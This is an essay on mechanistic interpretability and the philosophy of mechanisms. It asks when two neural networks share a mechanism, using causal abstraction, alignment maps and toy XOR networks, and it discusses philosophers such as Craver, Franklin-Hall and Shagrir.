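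The accounts do differ on how the network computes its answer. The matrix method multiplies entries from one matrix by entries from the other, while a coset unit adds two numbers and checks whether they cancel. Two ReLU units can check this by computing the sum's absolute value, which is 0 only when the sum is 0. The clock and the pizza differ in the same respect. Researchers can determine which operation a network performs by examining its units. Whether the operations amount to different algorithms depends on whether "combine two matrices" counts as one basic step.

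Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) try to unify the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They point out that the coset pattern guarantees perfect accuracy only under several additional assumptions, and that Stander and colleagues did not explicitly investigate how far trained networks meet them. A network could show the pattern while something else accounts for part of its accuracy. Until someone checks the assumptions, the pattern shows what the units respond to but doesn't fully explain how the network gets the right answer.

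McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group will contain approximate cosets. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations. The definition of "approximate coset" for modular addition already fits every sinusoidal unit, and testing the conjecture on other groups will require a more general definition. If that definition is equally permissive, two networks could both satisfy it even if one multiplies matrices and the other checks for cancellation.

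## Same causal structure at a chosen level of description

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on which steps count as basic. In causal abstraction, a researcher first makes that choice by writing down a simpler model with named variables, then tests whether interventions on the network have the effects that the simpler model predicts. By this criterion, two components have the same mechanism if the same simpler model passes the test for both.

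### Intervening and abstracting

A causal model has an input, a set of variables, and a rule for calculating each variable from the input and earlier variables. An intervention replaces one variable's rule, for example with a constant, and leaves the other rules unchanged. Network 1 is a causal model whose variables are h1, h2 and the output. The procedure "at least one, but not both" is another, with variables OR, AND and an answer that is 1 exactly when OR is 1 and AND is 0.

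An alignment map translates the network's internal values into values of the simpler model's variables. For Network 1, the map reads OR from h1 and AND from h2. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if the map meets two conditions. In ordinary runs, translating the network's values must give the values that the simpler model calculates from the same input. The two models must also agree under interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out on the simpler model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states this in one line, which in slightly adapted notation is

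τ(Solve(N, I)) = Solve(A, ω(I)).

Here N is the network, A is the simpler model, and I is an intervention on the network. "Solve" gives all the resulting values, τ translates values, and ω translates interventions. Mathematicians describe this condition by saying that intervening and abstracting commute, meaning that doing them in either order gives the same result.

For example, suppose we give Network 1 the input (0, 1) and set h2 to 1. The output unit computes [1 − 1 ≥ 1], so the network outputs 0. In the simpler model, OR is 1 on this input, and setting AND to 1 also makes the output 0. The two models give the same output for all four combinations of h1 and h2, including h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, which no input produces.

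Network 2 fails even without interventions. Both of its hidden units are 0 on (0, 0) and on (1, 1), but OR is 0 on the first input and 1 on the second, so no map, however complicated, can recover OR from the hidden values.

### Where a variable may be located

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is represented. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, therefore divides the network's variables into blocks that don't overlap. The map must calculate the value of each variable in the simpler model from that variable's own block, and one further block holds the remaining network variables. For Network 1 and the OR–AND model, each hidden unit is a block.

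A variable can't be matched to its own block of units if the network spreads it over several units that also carry other variables. Researchers handle such cases by applying an invertible map to a layer's values, swapping some of the transformed values, and then undoing the map so that the network can continue. For example, rotating the hidden layer of an XOR network by 45 degrees turns h1 and h2 into their sum and difference, up to scale. The difference in Network 1 and the sum in Network 2 equal XOR, so swapping only that quantity makes either network give the right answer for the source input.

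Networks 1 and 2 therefore both fit a simpler model that computes one intermediate variable, "the bits differ", and outputs it as the answer. No single hidden unit in either network matches this variable on all four inputs. So the two networks share this interpretation if rotations are allowed, but not if each variable has to correspond to a single unit.

In large models, nobody can find the right rotation by inspection. Distributed alignment search trains the map by gradient descent, adjusting it until swaps in the network produce the answers that the simpler model predicts. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps for which the prediction is right. A high score is supposed to show that the network implements the simpler model. But the search optimises the map for this kind of success, so how much a high score shows depends on what the map can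 do by itself.

### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva use causal abstraction to define when two interpretations are equivalent. An interpretation's implementations are all the settings of a given architecture that it describes correctly, within an error bound, under some alignment map from a permitted class. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, even if they are worded differently. For example, "at least one, but not both" and "not neither, and not both" are equivalent because they correctly describe the same networks.

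To allow for a tolerance, Sun and Toneva measure how far apart the two sets of implementations are. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets and d(F, G) is a distance between two implementations, the distance between the sets is

max( sup over F in S₁ of inf over G in S₂ of d(F, G), sup over G in S₂ of inf over F in S₁ of d(F, G) ).

The Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations is the largest distance from an implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other set. The interpretations are ε-approximately equivalent if this distance is less than ε.

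The XOR networks show why it helps to compare whole sets of implementations. Define the distance between two networks as the number of hidden values, out of eight across the four inputs, that differ. If either unit may play either role, the implementations of "at least one, but not both" have the hidden values of Network 1 or Network 3. The implementations of "one without the other" have those of Network 2, with the units in either order. Every member of the first set differs from every member of the second in four values, so the distance between the interpretations is 4. But Networks 1 and 3 also differ in four values, even though they share an interpretation, so a distance of 4 between two individual networks does not show whether they share one.

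Sun and Toneva define an interpretation's compression as the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. They prove that the difference between two models' internal representations sets upper and lower limits on the distance between their interpretations, and they use this result to support Congruity, a score for comparing models without interpreting them. The upper limit includes the compression of both interpretations, so it is uninformative when either interpretation has very dissimilar implementations.

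This definition relates interpretations to each other, and a network can have many, so sharing one of them does not sort networks into types. A stricter rule would require two networks to have exactly the same permitted interpretations, which is always an equivalence relation, even when the interpretations are only approximate. This rule also groups Network 1 with Network 3 and separates both from Network 2 if the permitted interpretations include the OR–AND model and the permitted maps can renumber units but not mix them. But a tiny change in a network's accuracy can push one interpretation over the error bound and so change the network's type.

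### Why "some level" is not enough

Sun and Toneva argue in their Theorem E.1 that we can't avoid choosing a level of description by saying that two networks have the same mechanism if they match at at least one level. They take two models that give the same outputs on a task, each with a circuit that reproduces those outputs exactly, and show in three ways that the circuits can be matched.

The first way is to reduce each circuit to a box that takes the input and returns the output. The alignment map ignores everything inside the box, and interventions are allowed only on the input and output, so the commuting condition holds. The two models agree on the task, so their circuits match at this level, as would any two functionally equivalent circuits.

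The second approach is to build a third network that runs both circuits side by side and averages their outputs. Because the two circuits give the same output, the average equals that output. A map that ignores either circuit turns the third network into the other, so both circuits are abstractions of the third network.

For Networks 1 and 2, the combined network has four hidden units. On (0, 1), the units from Network 1 are 1 and 0, and the units from Network 2 are 0 and 1. Both halves output 1, so the combined output, which is their average, is also 1. If we set Network 1's h2 to 1, its half outputs 0, as Network 1 would by itself. The other half still outputs 1, so the combined output is ½. Network 1 is therefore an abstraction of the combined network only if Network 1's output corresponds to the output of its own half, or if nobody intervenes on the hidden units. The proof works on either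 reading, but neither makes Network 1 a good account of the combined network's final output when someone intervenes.

This example also rules out a different criterion, under which two circuits share a mechanism if a single more detailed network implements both. Networks 1 and 2 meet this criterion, but so does every other pair of functionally equivalent circuits.

The third part of the theorem covers circuits that are not minimal, meaning that each has a spare variable whose value never affects the output. A single real number can store several others. Alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34, for example, gives 0.1324, from which we can recover both. With some care over numbers that have two decimal expansions, this gives a one-to-one correspondence between lists of n real numbers and lists of m real numbers, for any n and m. Sun and Toneva pack all the working variables of the first circuit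 into the spare variable of the second, do the same in the other direction, and match the outputs. Every complete setting of one circuit then corresponds to exactly one complete setting of the other.

However, a correspondence between settings is weaker than one between causal structures. The proof contains no derivation of the intervention condition, only the remark that it is easy to see. Suppose changing a working unit in the first circuit changes that circuit's output. In the second circuit, the packed copy of that unit is in a spare variable, which by definition cannot affect the output. The outputs can then match only if the translated intervention also resets the second circuit's output directly. If such translations are allowed, the condition no longer tests whether the output depends on the working variables in the same way in both circuits.

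The theorem's first part shows that all functionally equivalent networks match at some level, so a match at some level is not enough for two networks to implement the same mechanism. It does not show that every level is equally good. A defender of the privileged-criterion thesis can accept the whole theorem and still hold that one level is the right one.

### Any algorithm in any network

Fixing the simpler model and its variables doesn't solve the problem if the alignment map is unrestricted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any invertible function on each layer, then, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. This holds even when the test uses interchange interventions on the algorithm's internal variables.

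The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. The possible inputs must form a list, finite or infinite, as texts do. In every layer, different inputs must produce different internal states, and each possible output must be reachable from some state. The network must solve the task and have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely produce different states for different inputs in every layer if the numbers have unlimited precision.

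These assumptions give the map a great deal of freedom. Because each input produces a different internal state, the map can identify the input from that state, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and write it into one transformed coordinate. The other coordinates still distinguish the inputs. A swap then combines the variable from one input with the remaining coordinates from another. When the two inputs give the variable different values, no ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can assign it to any unused state of the layer, including one that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The match with the algorithm then comes from computation in the map rather than in the network, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting.

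The theorem does not apply to the small XOR networks because their hidden layers give some different inputs the same activations. This is why even an unrestricted map can't find OR in the hidden layer of Network 2. But the layers of large language models seem to preserve nearly all information about the input, so this problem is unlikely to rule out many algorithms in those models.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. They compared maps that leave the units as they are, linear maps that rotate or reflect a layer, and non-linear maps made from invertible neural networks. In the first task, a small network received four short vectors and had to determine whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. With non-linear maps, algorithms that compute these equalities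 fitted every layer nearly perfectly. With linear maps, they fitted the third layer substantially worse than the earlier layers, so a researcher using only linear maps might have concluded that the network represents the equalities early on. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

The maps did not succeed with every algorithm. One algorithm copied the first vector into its internal variable, and its score stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small, since the layer did seem to contain the information. In practice, the size of the map limits what it can do, even though the theorem imposes no limit.

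The second task was name completion, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and used this to choose the answer. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size and reached 100% on models with random weights. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. A model with random weights cannot complete names, so the map must have supplied most of the solution.

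The largest model began to show the ability to complete names after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout training, including before this point. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model's performance improved, as expected of a measure of what the model has learned.

Testing on new inputs can expose some of these maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored poorly. But the maps in their main experiments did well on test sentences that were not in their training data. Requiring a map to generalise therefore restricts which maps qualify, but someone has to decide how different the new inputs should be.

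### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The problem also arises with simple maps. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations made only of logic gates, in networks small enough to search exhaustively. For each of the 85 perfect circuits in their trained XOR network, they listed the ways of reading the units' values as 0 or 1. A reading counted as consistent if every unit's value followed from the previous units' values by some logic gate. This is the commuting condition for runs without interventions. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

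A unit can have more than one reading if it takes more than two values. For example, a unit that computes a + b has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. If we split these values between 0 and 1, the unit computes OR, and if we split them between 1 and 2, it computes AND. If the network also has separate OR and AND units that are enough to determine the answer, both readings of the first unit are consistent. If the only other unit is the AND unit, reading a + b as AND fails, because the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) then give the same values but need different answers. Redundancy therefore makes it easier for several readings to be consistent.

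Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network where they fit. They tested two algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, a count that omits any mapping contained in a larger one. Both algorithms had perfect mappings. Interventions reduced the number of explanations but did not single one out.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates. When they widened both hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of consistent circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. These figures exclude networks in which the search found nothing, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only the sparser circuits.

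Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with three units per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates to learn rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a drop because a network with more tasks should use its units more efficiently. If that is the reason, part of the multiplicity comes from unused capacity and not from the criterion. Large language models perform many tasks but also have far more units, so these experiments do not show which effect would be larger in them.

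In one larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the team searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. In the small networks, preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out.

Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they specify different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But explanations that differ only in location don't conflict when the question is whether two networks share a mechanism, because they describe two instances of the same type of mechanism. The finding that two different algorithms passed every intervention test in a single network is more serious, because a second network might match the first under one algorithm but not under the other.

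### What later components can read

The main reply to these results is that most of the maps describe encodings the network could never use. A component reads a variable if its weights make its value depend on that variable. Each unit in the next layer first takes a weighted sum, so it can read a variable that lies along a direction in the layer. It could not separate two numbers whose digits are interleaved. On this argument, an alignment map should count only if later components could decode the variable in the same way.

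One way to implement this idea is to require the map and its inverse to be continuous, so that small changes in a layer's values correspond to small changes in the variables. This excludes the packing trick in Theorem E.1, because no continuous map with a continuous inverse can turn two dimensions into one. But it doesn't exclude the non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues used to find a name-completion algorithm in random weights, because those maps were neural networks that are continuous in both directions.

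Requiring linear maps excludes them and gives more plausible results. Because the linear scores followed the model's performance, Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that the model encodes these variables linearly, but they could not turn this intuition into a formal argument. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly.

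The same paper mentions small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. If such a network uses these representations to produce the right sequence, its later steps can evidently decode them, so a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss variables that the network has. Whether an encoding is linear can also depend on which variable is considered. In the modular-addition networks, the two coordinates of a number's point on the circle are linear functions of the layer's values, but the point's angle is not.

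The argument that maps should be limited to what later components can read doesn't justify linearity either, except at the end of the network. A single unit can respond only to a weighted sum, but two layers of ReLU units can compute absolute values and approximate products. A variable in an early layer has many later layers to decode it, while a variable in the last hidden layer has only the output units. "Later components" could mean only the next unit, in which case linear maps are enough at every layer, or everything downstream, in which case the permitted maps should become simpler from one layer to the next.

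### When linear maps go wrong

Linear maps can also find variables that no later component uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a language model that correctly continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour stays the same on every input.

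Suppose the new unit is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one, and the model already has a direction that controls the verb, with the value −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. We run the model on "The man next to the counter" and replace its value along a direction halfway between the new unit and the verb direction with the value from "The woman next to the counter". The two sentences differ by 2 on the new unit and by 0 on the verb direction, so the swap adds half the total difference, 1, to each. The new unit goes from −1 to 0, which has no effect because the rest of the model doesn't use it. The verb direction goes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model now continues with "are".

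The subject's gender does not control whether the verb is plural in this model, but the swap makes it look as if it does. The swap has this effect because it joins two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search with linear maps also found such combinations in real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that success under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network, even when the maps are restricted to rotations.

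The example supports the idea behind the argument from reading but counts against using linearity to express it. Deleting the extra unit leaves the model's answer to every input unchanged, but the supposed gender variable disappears because the two sentences no longer differ along the halfway direction. A better restriction would exclude signals that affect no later component. In real models, however, few directions have no effect at all. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define when two directions operate independently, so someone would have to decide how weak an effect must be to count as none.

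### Whether the network sets the restriction

The network's weights determine many of the relevant facts, including which inputs a layer merges and how strongly each later unit responds to each direction. For example, the output unit of Network 1 responds only to h1 − h2, so the claim that it responds to h1 + h2 is wrong under any view.

The output unit of Network 1 reads h1 − h2, and the output unit of Network 2 reads h1 + h2. Both quantities equal XOR on all four inputs. If we take the argument from reading literally, so that only what later components read counts, the two hidden layers pass on the same variable, and Networks 1 and 2 have the same mechanism at that layer.

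One objection is that each hidden unit applies its own threshold, so h1 and h2 are computed separately before they are combined. If the variables are what the hidden units compute, Network 1 computes OR and AND, Network 2 computes "a without b" and "b without a", and the mechanisms differ. Both proposals take their variables from the network itself, the first from the combined input to the output unit and the second from the outputs of the hidden units. The weights don't determine which of these should define the mechanism.

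The argument from reading rules out fewer rotations in larger networks. A layer usually feeds many units with different weights, and together these units may respond to every direction in the layer. If they do, some combination of them could read the variables described by almost any rotation, so the restriction no longer favours one rotation over another.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* links the choice of maps to which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements a simpler model. For example, Networks 1 and 2 differ if swaps of single hidden units count as evidence, but not if the only swaps that count are those of the quantity the output unit receives.

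## Arguments that sameness of mechanism depends on a view

Whether Networks 1 and 2 count as sharing a mechanism depends on the choice of interventions, but this does not refute the privileged-criterion thesis, because one of those choices might be the right one. Some philosophers have argued for the stronger claim that the facts about two components cannot settle whether they share a mechanism until someone adds a choice. The four arguments for this claim concern the behaviour that a mechanism explains, how people sort mechanisms into types, how people label a device's states, and the logic of the word "same".

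### The behaviour that a mechanism is for

The philosopher Stuart Glennan argued in the 1990s that there are no mechanisms as such, only mechanisms for particular behaviours. Most philosophers who write about mechanisms now agree. The argument from this idea to view-relativity is short:

1. Every mechanism is a mechanism for some behaviour.
2. Which parts and activities belong to a mechanism depends on which behaviour it is for.
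3. People select the behaviour that they want to explain.
4. Therefore, whether two components implement the same mechanism depends on a selection that someone makes.

Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, supports the second premise by arguing that relevance to the behaviour determines where a mechanism ends, because two other criteria fail. The first is a natural boundary, such as the membrane around a muscle fibre. But the mechanism for muscle contraction includes neurotransmitters outside the membrane, and the fibre contains many parts that don't contribute to contraction. The second is the strength of the interactions between parts. Someone would have to choose a threshold, and the criterion would also include side effects and background conditions.

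A seemingly small change in the behaviour being explained can change which parts are needed for it. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Paclet and Duprat (2026) discuss a computer model in which 12 neurons control two muscles at an elbow. Without the signals from its tendon sensors, the model can still make smooth movements, though fewer and slower ones, but it no longer produces the three-phase pattern of muscle activity that the full model shows in fast, large movements. The tendon signals are necessary if "producing the movement" means producing that pattern, but not if it means moving the arm smoothly. Paclet and Duprat write that the observer chooses the output and the system does not determine it.

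In *Functions and Mechanisms* (2013), the philosopher Carl Craver argues that the world contains causes and effects but no functions. He holds that people attribute functions to pick out the causes that matter for what they want to explain. This position is called perspectivalism about mechanisms. Coelho Mollo's *Against Computational Perspectivalism* illustrates it with a laptop that can be divided into parts in two ways, both of which describe real causes. Someone explaining how the laptop computes will divide it into transistors and memory, while someone explaining how it gives off heat will divide it into power sources, fans and parts that get hot.

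The obvious objection is that choosing a question does not determine its answer. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* gives the example of the ancient physician Galen, who thought the heart moved clean blood past waste-carrying blood and so took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey later recognised that the heart works like a pump. Galen could ask how the heart filters blood, but his choice of question did not make the wall a filter.

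Kaiser attributes to Glennan a realist position built on this point. Specifying a behaviour precisely enough also fixes the boundary of its mechanism, whatever the researcher's interests are. A muscle fibre then has one mechanism for contracting and another for each of the other things it does, whether or not anyone studies them. By the same reasoning, for every behaviour there is a fact about whether two components share a mechanism for it, and a researcher who selects a behaviour only selects which of these facts to report.

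The philosopher William Bechtel denies that mechanisms have real boundaries, even after someone has specified which behaviour to explain. He cites findings that many biological processes have no characteristic timescale, and concludes that scientists impose both the boundaries and the timescale. Kaiser replies on behalf of realists that without boundaries, nothing would determine which parts belong to which mechanism, so there would be no mechanisms at all. Bechtel's evidence doesn't apply well to neural networks, because a network's units form a finite list and each run of a layered network has a definite beginning and end.

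One argument is that fixing the behaviour leaves other choices open. Paclet and Duprat describe experiments by Powell and colleagues (2021) on the nerve cells that control a crab's gastric mill, the part of its stomach that grinds food. Researchers can start the grinding rhythm by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide. The two rhythms are comparable but involve different neurons. When the team added a hormone, the rhythms diverged, even though the hormone acted on the same current in the same neuron both times. A signal from a sensory nerve, however, affected both rhythms similarly.

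Biologists call parts redundant if they are interchangeable, and degenerate if they produce the same output without being interchangeable. Paclet and Duprat conclude that the crab's two circuits are degenerate under the hormone and redundant under the sensory signal. On their account, degeneracy is a relation among a system, an output and a perturbation. They compare it to solubility, which is always relative to a solvent but isn't a matter of viewpoint.

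The comparison with solubility works better for degeneracy than for sameness of mechanism. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and neither result shows the other to be wrong. In the crab, however, the hormone has already revealed that the two circuits work differently, so a realist can say that the sensory signal merely failed to reveal the difference. On this view, two components share a mechanism for a behaviour only if no perturbation would reveal a difference between them.

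That rule is too strict. If we add 1 to the weight on a in the unit that detects whether both bits are on, the unit in Network 1 becomes [2a + b ≥ 2]. It then also fires on (1, 0), so the network wrongly answers 0 on that input. In Network 3 the unit becomes [3a + 2b ≥ 4], which still fires only on (1, 1), so the network still computes XOR. By this rule, Networks 1 and 3 would have different mechanisms, although they differ only in the order and scale of their hidden units. The realist can answer that adding 1 in Network 1 corresponds to adding 2 in Network 3, which has the same effect. This is a sensible way to match perturbations, but it does not follow from the choice of behaviour.

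The objection therefore refutes the view that selecting a behaviour makes the answer subjective. But the realist still lacks an answer that depends on the behaviour alone, because someone must also specify which perturbations count and how they correspond.

### Which differences make a different type

The next argument returns to tokens and types, and claims that the tokens don't determine the type:

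1. Two components in separate networks share a mechanism only if they contain tokens of one type of mechanism.
2. Two components with the same behaviour match under some description that leaves out enough detail, and differ under some description that includes enough.
3. Nothing about the components determines how much detail to include.
4. Therefore, whether they share a mechanism depends on how much detail someone chooses to include.

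Sun and Toneva's theorem that functionally equivalent circuits always match at some level supports the first half of the second premise. The third premise is the contested one. Craver defends something close to it in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), where he criticises the idea that scientists could use mechanisms to determine objectively which kinds of thing there are. He argues that people rely partly on convention to decide whether two mechanisms are of the same type and where one mechanism ends and another begins. For example, anyone who sorts diseases by their mechanisms must already have a way to sort the mechanisms.

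If a theory of mechanisms specified the correct parts and amount of detail, we wouldn't need convention to choose them. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the existing theories don't. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters when others reach it. The textbook explanation describes membranes, channels that open, and ions that flow through them. One could instead divide the neuron into four large chunks along its length. The incoming neurotransmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases neurotransmitters. This description is true and gets the causes in the right order, but nobody would accept it as a good explanation. Franklin-Hall calls this a carving error. An atom-by-atom description makes a zooming error, because it uses genuine parts at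 the wrong scale.

She then checks whether the standards philosophers have proposed would exclude quarter-neurons. Craver requires that scientists can detect a good part with several independent devices and manipulate it to affect other things, and that the part exists under normal conditions. Quarter-neurons meet all these requirements. He also requires a part to have a stable cluster of properties. Quarter-neurons qualify if any stability is enough, but if only the most stable parts count, explanations have to be given in terms of basic physics, which most philosophers of mechanism want to avoid. A compromise is to require that a part keep its relevant properties under all the conditions in which the behaviour of the whole persists, but quarter-neurons meet this requirement too.

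Craver's best-known test is mutual manipulability. A part is a component of a mechanism if changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole can change the part. A quarter-neuron passes this test because, as Franklin-Hall points out, stimulating it can make the neuron release neurotransmitters, damaging it can stop the release, and stimulating the whole neuron changes what the quarter-neuron does.

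This matters for interpretability because ablation and interchange interventions are tests of the same kind. In Network 1, h1, h2 and the difference h1 − h2 all pass, because setting any of them to a new value can change the output, and changing the input can change any of them. A description with two hidden variables and a description with one therefore both pass, even though Networks 1 and 2 have the same mechanism under one description and different mechanisms under the other.

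One could avoid the problem by accepting whichever parts scientists use. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognise as a species. The approach describes which parts scientists use without explaining why they are right to use them, and it would make sameness of mechanism depend on the habits of a research community.

Levels raise a similar difficulty. Many philosophers hold that a good explanation describes the parts one level below the behaviour, and that a mechanism's immediate components are one level below it. Franklin-Hall objects that this definition is no clearer than the notion of a component. The definition also makes levels depend partly on people, since the behaviours that define levels "must be picked out by us".

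*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues against Craver, who holds both that functions are perspectival and that mechanisms have real levels. To explain something mechanistically, one first attributes functions to the parts, which determines which causal relations are relevant. Craver and Bechtel also hold that causes act only between things at the same level. They treat apparent causation across levels as a combination of same-level causation and part–whole relations. The attributed functions therefore determine which things share a level, so if functions are perspectival, levels are too.

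The paper's example is a pair of neurons that are at the same level in the explanation of synaptic firing but at different levels in the explanation of ephaptic coupling. When the first neuron passes a signal to the second across a synapse, the two interact, so they are at the same level. In ephaptic coupling, a group of neurons produces an electric field that changes the firing of another neuron. The field and the neuron it influences interact, so they are at the same level, and the neurons that produce the field are one level below. If the second neuron helps to produce a field that influences the first, it is therefore one level below the first in the explanation of ephaptic coupling.

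A realist can avoid this result by finding an objective basis for functions. For example, if natural selection favoured synaptic signalling but not ephaptic coupling, only the first hierarchy would describe the brain's true organisation. The paper's two authors disagree about how to respond to the argument. One gives up the claim that levels are real, and the other returns to looking for objective functions. They agree that the argument doesn't challenge the reality of parts and causes.

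The example also compares explanations of two different behaviours. Someone who accepts that levels are relative to a behaviour can say that the neurons belong to two hierarchies, both of them real. The example is a problem only for those who expect one set of levels to serve every explanation of a system, including anyone who assumes that a network's layers are its levels for every behaviour.

The main objection to the argument from types is that the problem may be solvable even though no one has solved it yet. Biologists classified many species correctly before anyone had a good theory of species. Franklin-Hall doesn't think her criticism refutes the mechanists' framework. She calls their account a story half-told, and she has proposed her own standard for when an explanation should stop adding detail. If some standard of this kind works, the third premise is false. Two components could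 then share a mechanism exactly when the best explanation of their behaviour is the same for both.

A defender of the argument can reply that the right amount of detail in an explanation depends on the question it answers. Suppose the question is why Networks 1 and 3 give the right answer on (1, 1). The best explanation is that a unit fires when both bits are on and cancels the other unit. This leaves out the weights, so the two networks share a mechanism. But if the question is why Network 3 still computes XOR after we add 1 to a weight but Network 1 doesn't, the explanation has to include the fact that the weights in Network 3 are twice as large.

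This reply works, but it changes the argument by making the amount of detail depend on the behaviour someone wants to explain, as the argument from behaviour already claimed. A successful standard for explanations would leave the argument from types with little to add. Until someone finds one, researchers have to choose the amount of detail themselves. Blass and colleagues found that programmers similarly differ over whether two algorithms are the same, depending on their purposes.

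### One device, two gates

In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), Oron Shagrir describes an electrical device with two inputs and one output. It responds to three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) and high (over 5 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

Engineers usually describe such devices with only two values, 0 and 1, so they have to decide where the middle range belongs. The order of the inputs makes no difference, which leaves six cases:

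| Input voltages | Output voltage | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

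Under the first grouping, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. Under the second, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Someone can change the grouping without touching the device. This gives the following argument:

1. The device computes AND under one grouping of its voltages and OR under another.
2. Its physical behaviour fits both groupings equally well.
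3. Components that compute different functions do not have the same mechanism.
4. Therefore, whether the device has the same mechanism as an ordinary AND gate depends on how someone groups its voltages.

Shagrir argued instead that what the voltages represent determines which function the device computes. If he is right, the person describing the device doesn't choose the grouping, but anyone comparing it with something else first needs to know what its states represent.

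The device does rule out some groupings. If low and high both counted as 0 and middle counted as 1, two inputs of 0 would give 0 when both are low but 1 when one is low and the other high, so the input labels would not determine the output label. The argument therefore shows only that the device allows more than one reading, not that one can read any computation into any device.

If Shagrir's device receives only low and high voltages, its output is low, middle or high depending on whether neither, one or both of the inputs are high. A neural network unit that computes a + b behaves the same way, and one can read it as either OR or AND.

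Joe Dewhurst responds in *Individuation Without Representation* (2018) that the physical structure of a device is enough to identify its states. On his approach, this device has three kinds of state because it responds differently to three ranges of voltage. "AND" and "OR" are then two ways to simplify a single three-valued table. Two devices have the same mechanism if they have the same physical table, whatever labels anyone gives them. This is a good answer to the second premise, since we can derive both simplifications from the full table but can't reconstruct the table from either one.

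Dewhurst's standard separates devices that most people want to group together. By that standard, an ordinary AND gate could never compute the same function as Shagrir's device, because it responds to two ranges of voltage. Two ordinary AND gates that switch at different voltages might not match either. Coelho Mollo notes that Dewhurst questions whether physically different systems can perform identical computations. Coelho Mollo thinks they can, if their physical states vary in "relevantly similar" ways. That is more plausible, but someone still has to choose which similarities are relevant, and Dewhurst's response was supposed to avoid that choice.

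### Whether computing is a matter of perspective

In a separate 2018 paper, Dewhurst goes further, arguing that a device computes something only relative to an explanatory perspective. He accepts that, on this view, almost any physical system computes something, although its structure limits what it can compute. Coelho Mollo's criticism of this position is the most developed case against perspectivalism about computation.

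He first strengthens his opponent's position by distinguishing thin perspectives from thick ones. A thin perspective is just one person's interest, and someone who has one can regard a lamp as computing a function that returns its input unchanged. A thick perspective includes the theories, methods and standards of a scientific community. It rules out treating the lamp as a computer, because doing so doesn't help anyone predict or control the lamp. Someone with a thick perspective can also distinguish correct computation from error, because the perspective includes an account of what a system is supposed to do.

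Coelho Mollo then asks whether a thick perspective reveals facts that would hold without it. A perspectivalist who says yes adds nothing to other theories. If these facts concern only causes and effects, perspectivalism is the same as an existing theory, on which a computation is just an abstract pattern of causes. If they also include what the system is supposed to do, it is the same as the theory Coelho Mollo defends.

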